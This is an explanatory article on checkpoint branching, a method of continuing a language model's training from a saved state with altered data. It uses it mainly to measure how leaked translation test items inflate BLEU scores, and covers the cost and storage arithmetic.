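# Checkpoint branching: testing many changes to training data against one baseline model

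## What is checkpoint branching?

Checkpoint branching is a method for measuring how a change to a language model's training data affects the model. Researchers train one model as usual and save its state at intervals. They then continue training from a saved state several times, each time with a different change to the data, and compare the results with a continuation that had no change. The method suits the study of contamination, the presence of evaluation examples in training data. Contamination can raise a model's score without improving its ability, so anyone who relies on the score needs to know the size of this effect. The name comes from *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues, 2025), which compared 42 contaminated conditions with one clean model at each of two sizes. Other groups have used the same design to study factual knowledge and gender bias.

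### The parts of a training run

A language model assigns probabilities to text, which it handles in short units called tokens (words or pieces of words). Its predictions depend on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict a large body of general text. It begins with random weights. At each step the training program takes a small portion of the text, a batch, measures the model's prediction error on it (the loss), and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, write the basic update as

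θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η ∇L(θₜ₋₁, Bₜ)

θₜ stands for the weights after step t, and Bₜ for the batch. The gradient ∇L points in the direction of rising loss, so the update subtracts it, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Recent models are usually trained on each piece of text only once.

The learning rate changes over the run according to a schedule. It typically climbs during a short warm-up and then declines, so a late batch tends to move the weights less than an early one.

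Most large runs use a more complex optimizer than the formula above. Adam and its variant AdamW keep running averages of past gradients and of their squares for every weight, and compute each step from those averages. The averages form the optimizer state, and through them a batch keeps affecting the weights after its own step. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, fed invented facts to partly trained models and found that the probability of a fact kept rising for several steps after the batch that contained it. At their settings, a gradient's contribution to the running average takes about 50 steps to fall to 0.5% of its starting value. A continuation that begins with an empty optimizer state loses the effect that recent batches would still have had on later steps.

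Data order is the sequence in which batches are used in training, normally set by a random shuffle. A number called the seed determines the shuffle and other random choices, including the initial weights.

A checkpoint is a saved state of a training run. The weights are enough to use the model, but resuming training exactly also requires the optimizer state and the position in both the schedule and the data. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), a report on speech recognition, warns that two consecutive jobs of 20,000 steps are generally not equivalent to one job of 40,000, because a restart can rebuild any of these components differently. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released a suite of models with an unusually full training record: 154 checkpoints per model, the same data order for every model, and a tool that reproduces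 the contents of each batch.

### The procedure

With those parts in place, a branching experiment on contamination runs as follows.

1. Clean the data. Researchers search the training text for evaluation examples and remove the overlap, either from the text or from the test. Kocyigit and colleagues dropped the affected examples from their tests. The developers of the open model described in *Olmo 3* (2025) deleted matching text from the data for a late stage of training instead, and their first attempt failed on one reading-comprehension benchmark because of a preprocessing fault. If the search misses examples, the supposedly clean model has seen part of the test as well.

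2. Train the baseline run on this data from random weights, and save checkpoints along the way.

3. Choose the branch point, the step at which a branch leaves the baseline run. The choice depends on the question. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, wanted to know which documents teach a model a fact, so they looked for the interval in which the model first answered a given question correctly and then went on doing so.

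4. Change the data that comes after the branch point. The test material usually replaces other tokens, which keeps the length of training the same. Chang and colleagues put each invented passage into one sequence of an original batch and left the rest of that sequence as it was. The amount of injected material is the dose, which researchers state as copies per example or as a share of training tokens.

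5. Continue training under the inherited settings. The program restores the weights and the optimizer state, picks up the schedule where it stood, and goes through the remaining batches in their original order apart from the change.

6. Obtain the clean reference, the model without the intervention. This can be the baseline run itself at the same later step, or a fresh continuation on unchanged data. Nadkarni and colleagues retrained on the original batches too, because even exact repeats of the same stretch of training gave them slightly different models.

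7. Evaluate the branches and the clean reference with the same questions, prompts and scoring, and subtract.

Researchers used this design before it was called checkpoint branching. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020, first released in December 2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues copied image-recognition networks partway through training, then continued training the copies with the data in different orders to study the noise of training itself.

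Biderman and colleagues then used this method to change a language model's training data. They took Pythia models of four sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (weights), and went back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end, about 7 per cent of the run. They then repeated the rest of the training on the same data in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. On WinoBias, a test of whether a model ties occupations to a gender, the retrained models favoured the stereotyped answer less often, and the largest became biased in the opposite direction. Biderman and colleagues argue that comparing models trained on two different datasets would not have isolated the effect of the pronouns, because the datasets would also differ in many other ways that could explain the result.

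Researchers studying data contamination adopted the method soon afterwards. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted four copies of each question from four benchmarks into the training data of partly trained OLMo models, whose data and checkpoints are public. The original OLMo runs served as the clean baseline, so the team didn't have to train one. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose by an average of 17 percentage points right after the exposure, but most of that gain disappeared as training went on. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) call such studies "continual pretraining experiments", and they have released a software package for running them on OLMo 2 and OLMo 3.

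### With the intervention and without it

All these experiments seek the outcome with the intervention minus the outcome without it, for the same model. Lesci and colleagues give the definition for a single training example:

τ = Y(g) − Y(∞)

Y is the model's performance on the example at a later checkpoint, g is the step at which the model trained on the example, and ∞ means the model never trained on it. For contamination, Y can be the score on a whole test and g the period in which the test items appeared.

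We can observe only one of the two terms for a given run. If a model trained on a question at step 50,000, we can't observe the score it would have had without that question. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. We need a substitute for the missing term, and it can come from two places.

One comparison is within the same model, against similar questions it never saw. In separate experiments on small models, Bordt and colleagues kept 10,000 benchmark questions out of the training data and compared accuracy on those with accuracy on the questions they had inserted. This comparison fails if training on one question helps with another. Every common benchmark they inspected contained near-duplicates, or questions whose context gave away the answer to a different question, so they had to filter these out first. For a model that somebody else has already trained,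 an analyst cannot choose at random which questions leaked, and the leaked questions may be easier or harder than the rest. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes the usual practice of comparing scores on the full benchmark and on its apparently clean part as only correlational.

The other stand-in is a second run that did not get the intervention. Both models answer the same questions, so subtracting one result from the other removes the effect of the questions' difficulty. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on memorization and privacy, points out that this also removes the effect of anything the model would have learned about the questions from the rest of its data. The remaining difference is the effect of the items themselves plus noise, which can be considerable with a single pair of models.

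Branching from a shared checkpoint reduces that noise. Two models that start from different random weights and read their text in different orders drift apart throughout training, with or without contamination. Averaging over many such pairs deals with the drift but takes a great deal of compute, and Lesci and colleagues note that the average describes an architecture rather than any particular model. Two branches from one checkpoint have identical weights and optimizer state at the branch point, so nothing earlier in training can explain a later difference between them. If they also receive the same background batches afterwards, only the changed data and small hardware irregularities can make them differ. A clean branch that meets these conditions, with the same number of steps and the same settings, is called a matched clean continuation.

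Kocyigit and colleagues give this reduction in variance and the saving in computation as their two reasons for branching. But the result is narrower because it describes only one set of initial weights and one data order. The same change to the data might have had a different effect on another baseline run.

Even if the clean and contaminated models match in every other way, the difference between their scores may not all be inflation, meaning the part of a score gain that comes from exposure to the test items and does not carry over to comparable unseen ones. Test items are often good teaching material, so a model may learn something from them that does carry over. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (Kocyigit and Yildirim, 2026) describes a way to separate the two. The researchers contaminated models with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and also tested them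 on GSMPlus, a set of altered versions of those problems. They measured inflation as the contaminated model's lead over the clean model on GSM8K minus its lead on GSMPlus. If the leads were, say, four points and one point, three points would count as inflation and one as learning that transfers.

### Other ways to run the experiment

The most direct alternative is to train a new model from scratch for every condition. This allows contamination anywhere in the run, including the first steps, and requires no restart. Early contamination studies worked this way, and the compute required kept their models small. Magar and Schwartz, in *Data Contamination* (2022), pre-trained BERT models, a small type of language model, with the test data confined to the first, middle or last third of training. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*,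 worked mainly with models of 124 million parameters and three seeds per condition. Unless the experimenter fixes both the initial weights and the data order, the models can diverge by chance throughout the entire run. Kocyigit and colleagues also object that neither study first checked whether the ordinary training text already contained test examples.

Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a narrow set of examples, costs far less and works on large models. In *Time Travel in LLMs* (2023), researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, with all its default settings, to contaminate GPT-3.5 once for each part of a dataset. They had no control over the model's earlier training data. Fine-tuning also usually uses a different learning rate and batch size from pre-training, and the test items appear close together, whereas a real leak would scatter them among billions of unrelated tokens.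 Singh and colleagues therefore consider fine-tuning a less clear guide to contamination spread through a pre-training corpus.

Continued pre-training comes closest to branching. The researcher takes a finished public model and trains it further on general text with the pre-training objective, once with the test items mixed in and once without. Kocyigit and Yildirim did this with Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models of up to 4 billion parameters, placing five copies of the test items in the first 2 billion of 25 billion tokens. The two versions of each model start from the same weights, so they are well matched. However, the added training doesn't continue the original run exactly. Kocyigit and Yildirim had to add a new warm-up and then chose a small constant learning rate, because they reasoned that the original run had probably ended near such a value. They also had to put together their own data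 mixture, because web text alone made the models markedly worse at mathematics and coding. They state that full pre-training runs would have been ideal but that they lacked the computing power.

A finished model may also have been trained on some of the test data before the experiment begins. Both twins then start with some of the answers, and subtracting one twin's score from the other's removes that part of the effect. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) reports experiments of this kind on GPT-2 Large, and treats the measured effects as a lower bound because OpenAI never published the model's training data.

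## How were 42 contaminated conditions compared with one clean model?

Kocyigit and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown earlier exposure by training their own baseline from random weights on text they could search. They chose machine translation as the test task. Each translation test item pairs a source sentence with a human translation (the target), so researchers can leak either one alone or both together. They can also compare languages that are common in the training text with languages that hardly occur in it.

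### The baseline run

The Google team trained two models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Both trained on the same 325 billion tokens over 155,000 steps, with 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens per step. After the warm-up, the learning rate followed a cosine schedule, declining smoothly along half a cosine wave. The team fixed the initial weights and the order of the data, so all the findings come from a single seed. The team thinks 325 billion tokens was probably too much for the smaller model, but using the same data for both sizes made it easier to isolate the effect of size.

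About 60% of the tokens came from Dolma, an open collection of English text, and 35% came from eight of the many languages in MADLAD, a collection of web text. The amounts per language were very uneven, with 56 billion tokens of Russian and 30.5 billion of German but only 1.4 billion of Hebrew. The remaining 5% was parallel text, meaning sentences paired with their translations, taken from the training material for the 2023 translation task of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Models of this size need parallel text to translate well. Because the clean models had been trained on it, they could already translate, and the experiment measured how far leaked test items raised scores above that level.

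The test items came from WMT's 2023 test sets. The study's main text lists ten language pairs, including English to German, Hebrew to English and Czech to Ukrainian. The detailed results cover three more, which involve Japanese or Chinese.

### Searching for test items already in the training text

Before training, the team searched the training text separately for the source and target sides of each test item. The search program split each side into overlapping runs of eight tokens (8-grams) and looked for each run in the training text. It extended every match in both directions for as long as the two texts agreed, then divided the length of the longest match by the number of tokens in that side. If the result exceeded 70% on either side, the team counted the item as contaminated. The team took the threshold from the developers of PaLM, an earlier Google language model, and the longest-match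 score from Singh and colleagues, who proposed it as an alternative to adding up all the matching stretches.

Scoring each item by its longest single match keeps ordinary sentences that merely combine several common phrases. Suppose a sentence has 40 tokens, and two separate stretches of 16 tokens each occur somewhere in the training text. Together they cover 80% of the sentence, but each covers only 40%, so the item stays in the test. A single match of 30 tokens, or 75%, would remove it. A real copy can also stay in the test, because the team did not normalize the text, and a difference in capitals or punctuation can cut a match short.

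The search flagged 681 WMT items, leaving 9,491, and 900 items from FLORES, a translation benchmark with many low-resource languages, leaving 2,136. The team describes the total as around 10% of the test data, but the share was about 7% for WMT and 30% for FLORES. Most of the flagged items matched on one side only. Those that matched on both were generally simple sentences that are common on the internet, such as a line referring readers to a privacy policy. The team dropped all the flagged items, and 162 more from the WMT 2024 tests, which served as unseen material.

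Many of the remaining WMT items still had partial matches below the threshold, so the models may have had slightly less to gain from the deliberate leak.

### The grid of conditions

The experiment varied three things. One was the mode of contamination: the source sentence alone, the target sentence alone, or the full pair. Sentences leaked alone appeared as plain text. In a full pair, each sentence came after the name of its language, the same format as in the team's test prompt.

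The second factor was timing. Early exposure came 30% of the way through training, middle exposure at 60% and late exposure at 90%. Uniform exposure scattered the items at random between the 30% and 90% marks. The third factor was the dose, which was 1, 10 or 100 copies of each item.

Branching from the baseline for each condition saved 53.6% of the total training budget. Test items replaced fewer than 5% of the examples in any batch. This limit kept the share of parallel text roughly constant and ensured that test items always appeared among ordinary text.

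Three modes, four schedules and three doses make 36 combinations. Kocyigit and colleagues also tried two further formats for leaking both sides of an item. Both presented the source and target as separate texts, placed in different batches in the split format and in the same batch in the batched format. The study does not list the full set of conditions, and the January 2025 preprint gives the total per model size as 42 in its introduction but 46 in its conclusion. The version published in July 2025 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, has the same abstract and headline results.

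### What a BLEU score measures

The main results are in BLEU, a score for the overlap between a machine's translation and a human one. *BLEU*, a 2002 IBM paper by Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, bases the score on the share of words in the machine's output that also occur in a reference translation. Each word counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. If the reference contains "the" twice, the share for an output consisting of "the" seven times is therefore 2/7 instead of 7/7.

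The same calculation for runs of two, three and four words rewards correct word order and fluency. With p₁ to p₄ as the four shares over the whole test set, the score is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

BP is a penalty for output that is too short. It equals 1 if the output is longer than the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output. If 60% of single words match, along with 35% of pairs, 20% of triples and 12% of four-word runs, and the output is as long as the reference, the score is about 0.27. Researchers now usually multiply the score by 100, so they would report 27.

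Good translations can score low on BLEU because a sentence has many acceptable translations. One of the human translators whom Papineni and colleagues tested scored only 25.7 against two reference translations and 34.7 against four. A contaminated model that has memorized the reference can reproduce its exact wording, which even an excellent translator would be unlikely to produce. BLEU is therefore sensitive to contamination, but a rise in the score may come from a few sentences reproduced exactly or from many that moved slightly closer to the reference.

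*Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared BLEU with human judgements of 6,530 pairs of translation systems. When one system was an improved version of the other, a lead of 2 BLEU points agreed with the human ranking about 90% of the time. For unrelated systems the figure was about 55%, which is close to chance. Two branches of one baseline are closely related, so a gap of 2 points between them would normally suggest a real difference in quality, but that inference fails when the test set has leaked into the training data.

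### Full pairs, copies and model size

The clean 8-billion-parameter model scored 30.95 on English-to-German translation. Adding full pairs late in training raised the score to 34.34 with one copy, 40.64 with ten and 47.55 with a hundred. The clean 1-billion-parameter model scored 21.71, and the same additions raised its score to 23.37, 25.60 and 28.70, respectively.

The results were similar for the other language pairs. Full pairs raised the score in 77 of the 78 late-exposure comparisons that Kocyigit and colleagues report in their tables. The following averages, calculated from those tables, cover all 13 language pairs and show the change in BLEU relative to the clean model of the same size.

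| Model and mode | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, source only | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 1B, target only | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| 1B, full pair | +1.1 | +3.4 | +5.2 |
| 8B, source only | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| 8B, target only | −0.1 | +0.5 | +1.1 |
| 8B, full pair | +2.0 | +8.0 | +14.6 |

The gain from each additional copy fell quickly. For the larger model, the first copy added 2 points, the next nine about 0.7 points each, and the next ninety about 0.07 each. Jiang and colleagues had found with smaller models that scores can rise and then fall as the number of copies grows. Kocyigit and colleagues saw this in some language pairs, but most scores kept rising. The one case among the late-exposure results for full pairs was the smaller model on English to Japanese, which scored 5.23, 6.46 and 5.98 as copies increased.

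The larger model gained more at every number of copies, and the gap between the two sizes widened as the copies increased. On these averages, its gain was 1.9 times the smaller model's with one copy, 2.4 times with ten and 2.8 times with a hundred. The study reports an average ratio of 2.5 over all the full-pair conditions. The larger model's higher starting score does not explain the difference, since its percentage gain was also larger on English to German, where a hundred copies raised its score by 54% and the smaller model's by 32%. A larger model seems to retain more from the same exposure, but two sizes are too few to establish how the effect would grow beyond 8 billion parameters, and the researchers do not assume that it would.

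The largest gain from late exposure was 22 points, on English to Czech, so late exposure does not account for the study's headline gain of up to 30 points for the larger model. Effects varied by schedule, and uniform exposure had the largest effect at the end of training.

Gains of this size can reverse a ranking. On English to Russian, the clean 8-billion-parameter model scored 15.42, while the smaller model, with an eighth of the parameters, scored 16.93 after seeing ten copies of the test. Anyone comparing the two scores without knowing about the leak would have preferred the smaller model.

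The team checked the results with MetricX, a learned measure of translation quality on which lower is better. For the larger model on English to German, the score fell from 3.64 for the clean version to 3.27, 2.38 and 2.21 as the number of copies increased. The overall pattern across modes and sizes matched the BLEU results, so the finding does not depend on BLEU's method of counting matching words.

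### Leaks of one side, and unpaired leaks

Exposure to the source sentences alone had no consistent effect. In the late-exposure results for the larger model, it raised the score in 16 comparisons and lowered it in 23. Adding more copies had no consistent effect either. On English to German, the clean model scored 30.95, and the contaminated models scored 31.95, 31.57 and 31.09 as the number of copies increased. On English to Russian, the score stayed about a point below the clean model's, however many copies were used.

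Leaked target sentences are more likely to inflate scores, since BLEU compares translations with them. Kocyigit and colleagues conclude that additional copies of either side alone do not significantly change the result. However, the late-exposure averages for target-only leaks do rise, by about one point, compared with nearly fifteen for full pairs. With a hundred copies, the larger model scored above the clean one in 11 of 13 language pairs. This rise may not be inflation, because the researchers found that one-sided leaks raised scores on the unseen 2024 tests by about as much as on the leaked ones.

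Most of the test items that the team had found in its own training text matched on one side only. These results imply that, at the sizes studied here, such matches would have distorted the scores much less than the same number of leaked pairs.

On the web, a test set's source and target sentences often sit in separate files, so the team added the split and batched formats. They tested each format with one copy, shown late in training. Both inflated scores more than the target alone, and batched more than split, but neither matched the prompted pair. The models therefore benefited from seeing both sides even when the two were not next to each other. The advantage over target-only exposure was greater for the larger model, especially in the split format.

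The order of the formats is less certain than the contrast between full pairs and single sides. With one copy, target-only and full exposure differ by about two BLEU points on the larger model, and the two unpaired formats fall between them. The full condition also both puts the source and target together and presents them in the same prompt format as the test. The study does not report a condition with adjacent sentences in another layout, which would have separated the effect of the pairing from the effect of the familiar prompt.

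### Differences between languages

The team also tested translation into English from three languages that they had deliberately left out of the training text: Achinese (written in Arabic script), Wolof and Yoruba. Even a hundred copies of the full pairs barely changed the larger model's scores, which went from 0.1 to 0.7 on Achinese, 1.4 to 1.3 on Yoruba and 1.5 to 1.8 on Wolof. Right after the exposure, the scores had risen by at most 3 points. Kocyigit and colleagues infer that, at least at these sizes, a model must have some representation of a language before contamination in that language can help it.

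Among the languages that the models did know, contamination helped more with translation out of English than into it, although the clean models were better at translating into English. With a hundred copies and late exposure, the larger model's score rose from 18.27 to 33.56 (84%) on English to Hebrew and from 38.62 to 59.93 (55%) on Hebrew to English. The gain in points in this example was larger into English (21.31 against 15.29), but the researchers report that in almost all their conditions the gain was larger out of English in points as well. They take the two results together to mean that a model needs a minimum of knowledge to benefit from contamination, and that above this threshold a weaker starting point leaves more room for inflation.

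*When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later complicated the finding on unknown languages. It examined Bloomz, a multilingual model whose developers had included FLORES in its fine-tuning data. Bloomz scored 87.55 on FLORES from English into Tamil but 0.11 and 0.82 on two other test sets, so it was reproducing memorized text rather than translating. Languages in which Bloomz could produce almost nothing still worked as source languages. Even from Ewe and Maori, which were not in its training data, it scored above 10 points into a few languages, and higher than the Llama model used as an uncontaminated control.

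To find the cause of the inflated scores, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on FLORES translations between English and ten other languages until it had heavily memorized them. Its scores then rose by up to 16 points on most language pairs it had not trained on, such as French to Tamil. Xhosa worked poorly as a target language but about as well as the others as a source. They conclude that scores are inflated because the model remembers the target text, and that a source sentence can trigger this memory if it is similar enough to the original. Names probably help trigger it, because Bloomz lost 10 to 20 points when the researchers replaced all the names in the source sentences. Llama also lost about 10 points, so memory explains only part of Bloomz's drop.

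The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Kocyigit and colleagues mixed small amounts of test data into ordinary pre-training text, while Tan and colleagues studied models that had learned the test data in a concentrated fine-tuning stage. The Bloomz and Llama models had also learned to give the memorized sentences in answer to translation requests, whereas the target-only condition presented the target sentences as plain text with no request attached. A model may need to connect a memorized sentence with a translation request before the memory affects its translation score. It is therefore safest to apply the Wolof and Yoruba results only to pre-training at these doses and model sizes, and not to take them as evidence that a leak in a rare language is harmless.

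### Why the comparison needed many conditions

Bloomz's scores leave little doubt that it memorized FLORES, but measuring how much this inflated them would require an otherwise identical model trained without FLORES.

One clean branch and one contaminated branch would solve that problem for only one kind of leak. If Kocyigit and colleagues had tested only ten copies of the full pairs late in training, they would have found a gain of about 8 points on the larger model. They could not have told whether the source, the target or the combination caused it, whether one copy was enough to matter, or whether another ninety would add much. The result on model size requires still more runs, because it compares the gain from contamination at one size with the gain at another. Showing that the gap between those gains widens with the dose requires the same comparison at several doses.

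The findings on languages depend less on the grid. A single contaminated branch and its clean counterpart, tested on all the language pairs, would have been enough to show that English to Hebrew gained proportionally more than Hebrew to English, and that Wolof gained almost nothing. The other conditions show whether this pattern holds at different doses and times.

Because every contaminated branch is compared with the same clean model, a clean score that happens to be unusually high on some test makes all the branches look worse on that test. This may have happened with English to Russian, where five of the six one-sided branches of the larger model with late exposure scored 0.3 to 1.2 points below the clean model. A few extra sentences seem unlikely to have damaged the model's Russian, and a chance high in the clean score would produce the same pattern. Comparing two contaminated branches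 directly avoids this problem because it doesn't use the clean score. With ten copies, the branch exposed to full English–Russian pairs scored 8.3 points above the one exposed to only the English sentences.

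## How much computation does branching save?

Without branching, the translation study would have needed 42 full training runs for the contaminated conditions at each model size, plus one for the clean model. Branching saves part of this work because each branch reuses the baseline run up to the point where it splits off.

### The cost formula

Let C be the computation in one full run, and let fₖ be the fraction of the run at which branch k leaves the baseline. If the branch continues to the end of the schedule, it costs C × (1 − fₖ). The baseline and K branches together therefore cost

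C × [1 + (1 − f₁) + (1 − f₂) + … + (1 − f_K)]

Training a clean model and K new models from random weights takes C × (1 + K) compute, where C is the compute for one full run. Branching saves C × (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_K), the compute for the training that the branches inherit, where fᵢ is the fraction of training completed when branch i starts. Excluding the clean model, which both designs need, the proportion saved is the average branch point, so branches that start at 50% on average save half.

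The formula assumes that every step takes the same amount of computation. This holds if the test items replace other tokens and the batch size stays fixed. The formula also measures machine time rather than waiting time. A laboratory with enough machines could train all the new models at once, and they would finish no later than the branches.

### Where the 53.6% comes from

Kocyigit and colleagues report that branching reduced their total training budget by 53.6%, but do not show the arithmetic. The calculation below is a reconstruction based on the design of their experiment.

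Each of the four schedules had nine conditions (three modes at three doses). The early branches had 70% of training left to run, the middle ones 40% and the late ones 10%. The uniform branches also had 70% left, because their first test items appeared at the 30% mark. In full runs, the 36 main conditions cost

9 × (0.7 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.7) = 17.1

The remaining six conditions probably came from the two extra formats for leaking both sides of an item. If the team tried each format early, midway and late in training, these conditions took 2 × (0.7 + 0.4 + 0.1) = 2.4 runs. The total is then 19.5 runs instead of 42, a saving of 53.6%. Adding the baseline run to both totals gives 20.5 instead of 43, a saving of 52.3%, so the published figure seems to leave the baseline out.

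The figures match to one decimal place, but that doesn't prove that the six conditions were arranged this way. Any six branches that together used as much compute as 2.4 runs would give the same percentage, and the study shows results for the extra formats only with late exposure. If all six had been late branches, the saving would have been 57.9%.

For each model size, 19.5 runs use about 6.3 trillion tokens, compared with 13.7 trillion for 42 runs. Branching saved the same percentage of computation for both sizes, but most of the total saving came from the larger model, which needs roughly eight times as much computation per token.

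### Cheap branches and the questions they can answer

The saving depends heavily on the branch point. The table shows the computation needed for ten branches, measured in full training runs. Without branching, the same tests would take eleven separate runs.

| Branch point | Ten branches | With the baseline | Saving against 11 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 | 8 | 27% |
| 60% | 4 | 5 | 55% |
| 90% | 1 | 2 | 82% |

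In the translation study, the nine late branches of the main grid together used only 0.9 of a run's computation. The 18 early and uniform branches used 12.6 runs' worth, almost three quarters of the 17.1-run total. Running only the late branches would have used the least computation, but the team would have learned only about leaks near the end of training. A late branch has little training left in which the model could forget the test items, and its learning rate is already low, so it cannot show how much of an early leak survives or what happens when copies appear throughout the run.

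Some questions can't be answered with late branches. Bordt and Pawelczyk wanted to know whether a model can complete passages word for word without ever having trained on them in full. Testing this requires keeping the passages out of the whole run. A checkpoint from an ordinary run has already trained on them, and the researchers note that removing them from the next 100 steps doesn't significantly change what the model has memorized.

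Stopping the branches before the end of the schedule also saves computation. For a different purpose, Bordt and Pawelczyk ran branches of 100 steps, a thousandth of the length of their main run. Branches this short can measure an immediate effect, but only if the changed data makes up a large enough share of the tokens. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens generally had no measurable effect. Replacing 0.1% had clear effects, and at 5% the model's loss on ordinary text began to rise slightly. We can't infer from a result at 1% over 100 steps what the same number of tokens would do if they were scattered over a full run.

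Stopping a branch early also leaves its learning-rate schedule unfinished. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models trained on 20 or 40 billion tokens, each with a complete schedule, with checkpoints taken at the same token counts from a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints did consistently worse on general tasks and mathematics. Stopping the clean and contaminated branches at the same step keeps the comparison fair, but the result then describes a model in mid-training rather than a finished one.

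### Storage

A checkpoint that can restart training is much larger than the model itself. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, count 14 bytes per parameter for a typical setup with Adam. The weights used for computation take 2 bytes. The other 12 hold a more precise copy of the weights and Adam's two running averages, at 4 bytes each. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this gives

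8 billion × 2 bytes = 16 GB for the weights

8 billion × 12 bytes = 96 GB for the rest

or 112 GB in total. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMTailor*, measured 112.47 GB for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 17.29 GB for one with about a billion.

Branching requires few of these files. Three branch points at 8 billion parameters take up 336 GB. Large training runs save full checkpoints anyway because they often crash. Han and colleagues cite 419 unexpected failures in 54 days of training for Meta's Llama 3. Branching only adds the storage needed to keep the files afterwards, which grows if the researchers want to choose their branch points later. Keeping 154 full checkpoints, as the Pythia developers did for each model, would take about 17 TB at this size.

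The branches produce many more files. Suppose a team saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps in branches that add up to 19.5 runs of 155,000 steps. It would have about 3,000 checkpoints, which would take up 340 TB if every one were complete. Evaluation needs only the weights, and saving only those would reduce the total to 48 TB. The team couldn't resume a branch from those checkpoints, so it makes sense to keep a complete checkpoint at the end of any branch that might be extended.

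### Evaluation

The formula leaves out the computation needed to test the models. Evaluating a branch once usually takes little computation compared with training it, but researchers who want to see an effect appear and fade have to test each branch many times. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) reports that one evaluation in which an OLMo 3 base model writes out its answers takes 0.78 hours. At that rate, testing 42 branches once takes 33 hours, and testing each ten times takes 328.

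The same study proposes a probe, a small predictor trained to estimate the score without generating the answers. It cuts the time per checkpoint to 0.05 hours, not counting the initial data collection and training. A probe developed on ordinary checkpoints might miss memorized answers in contaminated models, so researchers would first have to check it against full evaluations of such models.

Organizing evaluations better can also save GPU time. In *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), most of the jobs were evaluations. In one coding test, loading the model and other preparation took 29.5% of the time, and the GPU was idle for another 19% at the end while the program checked the answers. Running several tests in one job means loading the model only once.

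Some measurements take far more computation, which branching would not reduce. To study memorization, Biderman and colleagues gave Pythia models the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and checked whether the models produced the next 32. They estimated that testing all reasonable lengths of prompt and continuation would take about as much computation as retraining every model in the suite, so they used only this one setting.

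### Starting from public checkpoints

If another group has already trained the baseline and released its checkpoints and data, the researcher pays only for the branches:

C × [(1 − f₁) + (1 − f₂) + … + (1 − f_K)]

Reusing an existing baseline matters most in small experiments, where training a new one would take most of the computation. In their pronoun experiment, Biderman and colleagues retrained the 1.4-billion-parameter model twice, once over the last 7% of the run and once over the last 21%. Together, the two branches took 28% of the computation of a full run. Training a new baseline as well would have raised the total to 128%.

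Public checkpoints can also provide a clean reference for a model trained from scratch. Bordt and Pawelczyk trained a modified version of the 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model for 100,000 steps, which took 15 days on eight H100 GPUs. For the first 90,000 steps, they used the same initial weights, learning rates and background batches as the public run. They then lowered the learning rate to zero over the last 10,000 steps to complete their shorter run. For the clean model, they took the public checkpoint at step 90,000 and trained it through the same final 10,000 steps without the modifications. The clean model therefore needed a tenth as many training steps as the modified one, or about a day and a half at the same speed.

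Resuming a training run exactly requires the optimizer state as well as the published weights. Sun and colleagues warn that without the optimizer state, training can restart with large spikes or noisy updates. The files that hold this state are not always available. In *Optimizer and trainer states for OLMo-7B (Feb. 2024)*, GitHub user rahuln (2025) requested these files to continue training from the model's intermediate checkpoints. A developer replied that the team had deleted them by mistake. About two weeks later, the developer restored the first five checkpoints.

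The researcher also needs the data in its original order. For the translation study, the tokenized text alone would take up about 1.3 TB at 4 bytes per token. Rebuilding the batches from the same documents could produce different ones, because training programs join documents and cut the result into sequences of equal length. Lesci and colleagues point out that the Pythia models trained on deduplicated text went through part of it a second time, and that the second pass contained the same documents but not necessarily the same sequences.

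Training programs keep track of their place in the data in different ways. *OLMo numpy pipeline (dataset_type=olmo_grain)* describes a data pipeline for the training library MaxText. The record at each step depends only on the seed, the step number and the machine's share of the data, so the program can find its place again from the step number alone. Other programs save their place separately. NVIDIA's *Checkpointing in NeMo AutoModel* warns that a full checkpoint in online object storage is not self-contained, because the state of the random-number generator and the data loader is not stored with the model and optimizer. A researcher who copied only the model and optimizer could not resume the run exactly.

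Even with all the files, different hardware can prevent a rerun from matching the original exactly. OLMo-core, the training library for the newer OLMo models, can load a checkpoint onto a different number of GPUs from the one that saved it. With fewer GPUs, however, the program may have to process each batch in several parts and add up the gradients, which changes the rounding. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* restarted Pythia models from their published initial weights and found that the number of parts affected the match more than the type of GPU. No run reproduced the published weights exactly. For the 70-million-parameter model, the cosine similarity between the new and published weights (1 means that they point in the same direction) was 1.000 after two steps and 0.933 after 1,000.

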